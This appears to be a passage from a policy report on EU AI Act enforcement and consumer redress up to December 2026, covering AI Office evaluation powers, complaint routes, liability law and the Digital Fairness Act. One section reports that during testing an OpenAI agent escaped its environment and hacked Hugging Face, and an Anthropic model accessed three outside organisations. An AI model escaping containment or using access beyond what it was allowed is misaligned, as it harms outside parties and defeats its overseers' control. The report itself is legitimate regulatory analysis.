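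The AI Office has been moving towards treating outside evaluation as normal practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents the Office's October 2026 workshop report, describes such evaluators as a "key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b), although that provision does not mention them. The Office is also developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the provider. A provider that relied only on its own staff would now be expected to explain why, but it would not automatically be breaking the law. As of December 2026, EU law encourages independent evaluation of the most powerful models but does not require a third-party audit. The Code commits its signatories to independent evaluation, with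 exceptions.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

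The European Commission's power to evaluate models is the closest the EU has come to the audit BEUC had in mind. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access evaluators can have. This may include the model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission may make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It may also appoint independent experts, after checking any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

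These inspections are optional, however. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Most models may never be inspected. Business secrets in the file stay confidential.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in a speech that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office is asking about external evaluation even though the Act does not require companies to use outside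 evaluators.

OpenAI and Anthropic face the closest attention. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

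The investigations may fail because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this reading some support, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot override an exemption in the law.

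The incidents support BEUC's distrust of self-regulation, since both happened while the companies were running their own tests. They are weaker evidence for the audit BEUC wanted, because an auditor who examined only the finished model would have arrived after the escape. Preventing an escape would require an independent check of the test environment before the company switched the model on.

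## Complaints, compensation and enforcement

In its December 2023 statement, BEUC counted redress among the Act's strengths and did not call it inadequate. Pachl did the same in March 2024, in remarks quoted by EUbusiness. BEUC made its criticisms elsewhere. In a letter of October 2023 it asked for a right that the final Act lacks, and in statements on liability from 2022 and 2025 it predicted that consumers would struggle to get compensation.

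These positions are compatible. The Act gives consumers several ways to challenge a company, but no right to damages.

### Three routes and one insurance customer

| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Usually the provider or deployer | The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems, investigates |
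| Explanation (Article 86) | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III | The deployer | An account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Collective redress (Article 110) | Bodies that a government has approved, such as consumer organisations | Companies whose breach harms consumers as a group | A court order to stop the practice, or redress such as compensation |

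Suppose that in 2028 a woman applies for private health insurance. The insurer's new AI system wrongly infers from her prescriptions that she has a chronic illness, and the insurer charges her an extra €40 a month. The high-risk duties for health insurance, which the AI omnibus postponed, will apply by then.

A consumer can complain under Article 85 as soon as she has grounds to suspect a breach, for example that the provider never checked its training data properly. Complaints about an insurer's system normally go to the national financial supervisor. It can demand documents, order the companies to correct or withdraw the system, and impose a fine, but the consumer receives none of that money.

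Article 85 requires the supervisor only to take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, not to decide each case. In *AI Act*, BEUC's letter ahead of the third trilogue, Pachl and Fernandez (2023) asked for a right to take an authority to court if it failed in its duties. Parliament's version contained that right but the final Act does not, although national administrative law may offer something similar. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can go to court if a data protection authority leaves them without news of their complaint for three months.

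An explanation may help her more. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, announced a right to "meaningful explanations", and without one she might never learn that the system had classed her as chronically ill. To use Article 86, she must believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and its effect must be about as significant as a legal one. The insurer could argue that €40 a month is too little to qualify. Even if she gets an explanation, Article 86 does not oblige the insurer to correct the premium, have a person review it or refund anything.

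An insurance customer cannot start a collective action herself. An approved organisation must bring it, and the system's error must have affected many customers, not only her. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that these organisations can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive, the EU's law on collective redress. An organisation that only wants the court to stop the practice does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the insurer was negligent.

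Compensation is harder to win. A court can award it under the directive only where EU or national law already gives consumers a right to it, and the AI Act contains no such right. The organisation would have to show that the insurer broke the Act and then base its compensation claim on another law, such as national contract law. In its 2022 factsheet, BEUC had asked for both collective redress and a right to compensation for damage, but it got only collective redress.

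Her chances also depend on where she lives. In some countries a collective claim covers only people who sign up for it. BEUC (2024) describes a "late" version, introduced or planned in France, Belgium and Estonia, in which people sign up only after the court has ruled on liability. That would suit AI cases, where many victims do not know they are victims. Spain missed the December 2022 deadline for putting the directive into national law. According to BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2025), Spanish lawmakers removed the relevant provisions from a draft law in November 2024, and nobody had yet proposed new ones. ASUFIN, a Spanish consumer association, complained to the Commission.

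Consumer groups bring collective actions where the law allows them. BEUC's Dutch member, Consumentenbond, joined a class action in March 2024 that seeks compensation from Meta over privacy violations. A similar case over AI would need evidence about how a company's system works. This is partly why BEUC defended the public database of self-exempted systems in February 2026, arguing that removing those entries would make collective actions less effective.

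### Compensation for defective products

In the same week as the AI Act, Parliament adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, a separate law on compensation for defective products. Roccia's IAPP column, *A view from Brussels*, summarises the changes to the 40-year-old rules. The revised directive covers software, including AI, and treats the loss or corruption of data as damage. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for governments to write it into national law.

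A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

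None of this helps the insurance customer, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. People cannot claim solely for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

If a talking doll persuaded a child to self-harm, the parents would be in a much stronger position. The directive covers this kind of injury, and the court could presume a defect if the doll counted as high-risk and its maker had ignored the AI Act's requirements. But those requirements do not apply to toys until August 2028, so for the first twenty months of the new liability rules the parents would have to rely on a breach of another safety law or prove the defect in another way.

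### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law for people in the insurance customer's position, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims for kinds of damage that product liability law leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

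BEUC thought this too weak from the start, because the claimant would still have had to prove fault. The Irish Times' *Consumer body seeks stronger liability rules for AI* (2022) quotes Pachl calling that "a real let down" for consumers. Pachl was concerned that people harmed by an AI service would have less protection than people harmed by a product, and gave an insurance policy with a personalised price as one example.

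In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and governments. Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and national law already covered the same harms, and that more rules would bring more litigation and uncertainty. They had a point about injuries and damaged property, but there was much less overlap for discrimination and financial loss, which the revised directive excludes.

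BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025), sent in April with ARTICLE 19, Mozilla and three other organisations, urged the Commission to start work on a replacement. BEUC did not ask for the old proposal back. It wanted new rules that would at least include liability without fault, and it gave two reasons:

- Most people know only that an AI system has harmed them, and not which company in the supply chain is responsible, so they find it "very difficult, if not impossible" to prove that an operator was at fault.
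- National laws differ, so a person in one country may have a better chance of compensation than a person with the same complaint in another.

The first reason is convincing in the insurance case. The customer would have to find out whether the mistake came from the provider's model, the insurer's use of it or a pharmacy's records, and other people hold all the evidence. Liability without fault would spare her that search, but it would not settle what counts as harm. If the system had been right about her illness and national law allowed insurers to charge more for it, she would have no claim, however easy the rules of proof were.

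The Commission left open whether it would try another approach, but it does not appear to have proposed a replacement since.

### Older laws as a safety net

Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, the older laws that BEUC called a safety net matter more to consumers than BEUC could have expected in December 2023.

The insurance customer's best chance of getting money back is probably the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The insurer holds a false statement about her health, and she can demand that it correct the record. If the insurer broke the GDPR and this harmed her, she can claim compensation for financial loss and distress unless the insurer proves that it was not responsible. She may also be able to get her explanation under the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions and to have a person review them. Two days before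 BEUC published its December statement, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer's risk score.

The EU is now reconsidering parts of the GDPR as well. In June 2026 BEUC warned about another omnibus proposal that would let companies train AI on people's data without their consent. BEUC also expects that people will find it harder to learn how companies use their data and to challenge violations.

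Consumer law would help the customer if the insurer had misled her, for instance by telling her that everyone her age paid the same price. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, people harmed by misleading or aggressive selling can claim compensation. If the insurer had been open about the surcharge and the reasons for it, she would have a much weaker case.

Product safety law applies to the toys and voice assistants that BEUC called "basically unregulated", though it cannot lower an insurance premium. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required companies to consider how a product's learning functions affect its safety, unless a more specific law covers that risk.

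### Whether the authorities are ready

BEUC also asked for proper enforcement by well-resourced regulators. The Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money and staff and to report to the Commission on both every two years. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities.

Many governments missed that deadline. In February 2026 BEUC wrote that market surveillance structures were "still being put in place". It is unclear how many have caught up since, and even less clear how much money the authorities have. In a country without a working authority, nobody deals with the complaints that consumers have a right to make.

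BEUC had similar doubts about the AI Office. In the same paper, it welcomed the Commission's plan to have the Office directly supervise more AI systems. But it pointed out that the Office was already struggling to do its work with the resources it had, and wrote that "one bottleneck should not replace another."

In 2022 BEUC asked for a body of specialists to help national authorities, and for the Commission to have the power to step in when an authority did nothing. The Act largely meets the first request by setting up a scientific panel whose experts governments can call on. It lets the Commission settle disputes between national authorities, but gives it no general power to take over a case that one of them has neglected.

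As of early December 2026, no consumer complaint under Article 85 or collective action based on the Act has been widely reported. This is weak evidence about how well these routes work, because the general right to complain began only in August 2026, and most of the duties that an insurer or a lender could break do not apply for another year.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission responded to part of BEUC's safety-net request on 11 November 2026, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a "general safety net" but says it dates from before personalisation and the data economy. BEUC had made almost the same argument the day before in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, which describes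 the AI Act's scope as limited and says that the consumer-law safety net "needed to be reworked".

The proposal would fill some of the gaps that BEUC found in the AI Act. Article 17 recognises that certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use, which could matter for a chatbot or voice assistant that the AI Act leaves in a lower risk tier. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for the digital rights network EDRi, objects that companies would largely just have to provide an off switch for such features. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in.

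The insurance customer would gain less. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling only where they are likely to cause harm and the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect extra data to find out. Elsewhere the proposal ties vulnerability to age, disability, credulity or circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgment. If the same test applies to prices, a healthy adult wrongly classified as sick by a computer would not meet it. National governments could still set stricter rules for insurance, because the proposal keeps an existing exception for financial services. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal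 would protect consumers well from personalised prices.

The most useful change for BEUC may be in enforcement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, so it wants to replace the directive with a regulation. It could then investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. BEUC wanted a similar power to step in in 2022, but for the AI Act rather than consumer law. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only twelve months after it entered into force.
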